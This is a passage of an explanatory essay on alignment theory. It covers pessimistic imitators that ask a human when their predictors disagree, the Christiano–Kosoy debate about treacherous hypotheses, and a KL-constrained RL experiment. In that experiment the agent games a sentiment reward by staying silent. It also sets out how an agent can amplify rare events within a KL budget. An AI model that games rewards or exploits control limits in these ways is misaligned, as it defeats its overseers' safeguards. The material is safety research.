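A designer can get a useful cap by limiting disagreement directly, because the imitator computes θₜ before it acts. Suppose the imitator hands the rest of the trajectory to the human whenever the next θₜ would bring the sum above 0.1. The ratio is then at most exp(0.1), so Q* is at most 1.11 · P(E) for any number of steps. This guarantee does not depend on Theorem 1, but it does not limit how much of the work the human does.

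Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak. They do not know whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved. Since α must be well below w, the limit on Σθₜ³ grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. They suggest having the human act alone at first, which raises the weight of her policy unless most predictors behave almost identically. They offer no general way to estimate w, which is needed to choose α.

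In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked about a stronger guarantee, that the imitator causes a catastrophe at most 1 + ε times as often as the human. He expected the number of questions to grow at least as fast as 1/ε. Cohen thought the approach could achieve such a bound but had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that the problem was the proof technique, not the algorithm.

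### The travel agency

The paper's one experiment supports that view, though under easy conditions. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 predictors. A client quits if the recommendations become more than a hundred times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the client's preferred set.

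With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled about 4 per cent of the requests herself. The limit derived from Theorem 1 was about 6 × 10¹⁹ questions per run.

The paper also shows this caution at work in one run. At step 1,000, the kept predictors assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a particular recommendation for the second client. The predictor with the most weight gave 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. The predictors in this experiment disagree about ordinary requests from the start, so a few hundred answers are enough to tell them apart. None of them copies the agent perfectly until some decisive moment and then departs from it.

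### The price in questions

The example of the thousand predictors is the hard case. If α is at most 1/1000, the imitator keeps every predictor that has not yet erred. At each request, the predictor that is about to err has no action in common with the others. Every action therefore has probability zero under at least one kept predictor, and the imitator asks the clerk. It causes no catastrophes, but it asks N − 1 = 999 questions, one for every request. The regret over the same requests was only log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

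The method needs far fewer queries when errors coincide or come late. If all 999 bad predictors err at the same request, a single query exposes them. In the ledger restoration example, the imitator queries the human the first time the context appears in deployment. If it keeps what it learns from the answer, that one query prevents about 50 expected catastrophes.

In Christiano's hard case, even a cleverer method has to query the human N times. At every decision, N − 1 hypotheses agree and one dissents. The dissenter is wrong at every decision but one, where it is the true hypothesis and the majority recommends a catastrophe. Because the imitator can't identify that decision, it has to query the human every time.

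### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano in the same discussion with a rule that asks the human less often if most of the wrong hypotheses are harmless. Her sketch covers two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a starting weight of at least w and that the malign hypotheses together have at most m. It also assumes that asking is always safe, and that a predictor is safe if it uses any subset of the hypotheses that contains no malign ones.

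The imitator discards every hypothesis with a starting weight below w. At each step, it adds up the starting weights of the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong, separately for those that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than m, or if one total is zero. Otherwise it asks. Cohen explained that a lead of more than m makes acting safe because the leading action would still have the larger total if the malign hypotheses were removed.

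Each question is therefore about a nearly even split, and the answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/m) questions, the remaining weight is of order m. From then on, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more, so there can be only about m/w further questions. The total is of order

log(1/m) + m/w.

For example, if 10 of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses are malign, m is 0.01 and w is 0.001. The imitator asks roughly 7 questions in the halving phase and fewer than 20 afterwards. If 999 are malign, it asks 999 questions, as the pessimistic imitator does.

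Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a deterministic human. For a random human, he expected about (m/w)² questions, because a treacherous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly. Cohen also warned against assuming that the result extends easily to random humans, since probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum.

Christiano's main objection is that m/w might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At one question per second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 4 × 10²² years. His second objection is that running all the relevant hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each decision by m/w. Training a neural network, by contrast, resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and efficient systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time. His third objection is that waiting for a human may be dangerous if many safe systems stop to ask at the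 same time.

Kosoy answered the first objection by proposing a different starting distribution, which would remove the advantage that simulated civilizations gain from placing their copy of the data somewhere easy to specify. Christiano found this frightening because an attacker could exploit any gap in it. On computation, Kosoy pointed out that a malign hypothesis is an efficient program that models at least two possibilities, itself and the world it is attacking, but she had no finished algorithm. On waiting, she suggested starting with one AI project that researches how to organize the world, instead of trillions of robots.

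Cohen argued that the number of treacherous hypotheses matters more than their weight, because a single hypothesis with n times the weight of the truth still takes only one question to stop. Christiano replied that if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the intended program, then probably about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous programs are shorter than the intended one, since one could append useless bits to the first. Cohen accepted this. The number of questions the imitator must ask therefore depends on the same unresolved comparison of program lengths as the risk for an imitator that acts alone.

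### Reinforcement learning tied to an imitator

Developers often train a reinforcement learning agent with a penalty or limit that keeps KL(A‖Q) small, where A is the agent's distribution over trajectories and Q is the imitator's. This is a reverse KL, so the agent cannot do anything to which the imitator gives probability zero, but it can amplify the small probabilities the imitator gives to things the human would never do.

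If Q(E) is one in a million, the inequality for the reverse KL allows an agent with a budget of 10 nats to cause E in 76 per cent of its trajectories.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* proves a general version for a mixture over all programs, using the twin programs described earlier. When a simple event occurs for the first time, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within a bound. The bound depends on how many bits of code it takes to describe the event, the reward and the target value, but not on the agent's remaining lifetime.

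The paper's experiment used Mixtral as both the reference and a simulated student talking to the agent, which played a teacher. A separate model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent's reward was the sum of the scores. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of the budget on the first few empty messages. By then silence was the pattern, so continuing it used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently.

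According to the paper, it is implausible that teachers repeatedly say nothing in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats. The agent was therefore probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the proportion of empty messages stayed about the same or rose, which suggests that developers should watch the total KL rather than the average per token. The experiment used few training runs and a model from 2023, and silence is a mild failure. The results support the claim that an agent can amplify simple behavior that humans rarely show, but the experiment did not test whether the best-rewarded policies are generally simple.

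A limit on total variation would be worse than one on KL. Even if the reference is a perfect copy of a human who would never cause a disaster, a limit of 0.01 allows the agent to cause one in 1 per cent of trajectories. The paper proves that, under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more probable.

Its proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the reference. As long as the imitator keeps the human's policy, the lowest probability among the kept predictors is never higher than the human's own. Replacing the human's probabilities with these lower ones can only raise the log ratio, so

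KL(A‖P) ≤ KL(A‖pessimistic imitator).

A budget for the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the human, and if the human never causes E, the agent cannot either. For events that the human causes very rarely, the budget gives no stronger protection than a reverse-KL bound. An event that the human causes in one in a billion trajectories could still occur in up to 52 per cent of the agent's trajectories with a budget of 10 nats, and in up to 5.9 per cent with a budget of 1 nat.

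The remedy also requires a human to consult, because when the kept predictors disagree strongly, every possible action may exceed the budget, and the agent must then stop or ask for help. The paper adds that staying close to human behavior could keep an agent from using abilities beyond a human's.

Nobody knows how to compute or closely approximate the pessimistic imitator for large models, so the remedy could not be tested. The paper mentions an ensemble of networks as a possible step, but expresses hesitation about using one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. An imitator that keeps all of a thousand networks will ask for help if 999 make the same mistake and one copies the human, but it will act without asking if all thousand make the mistake.
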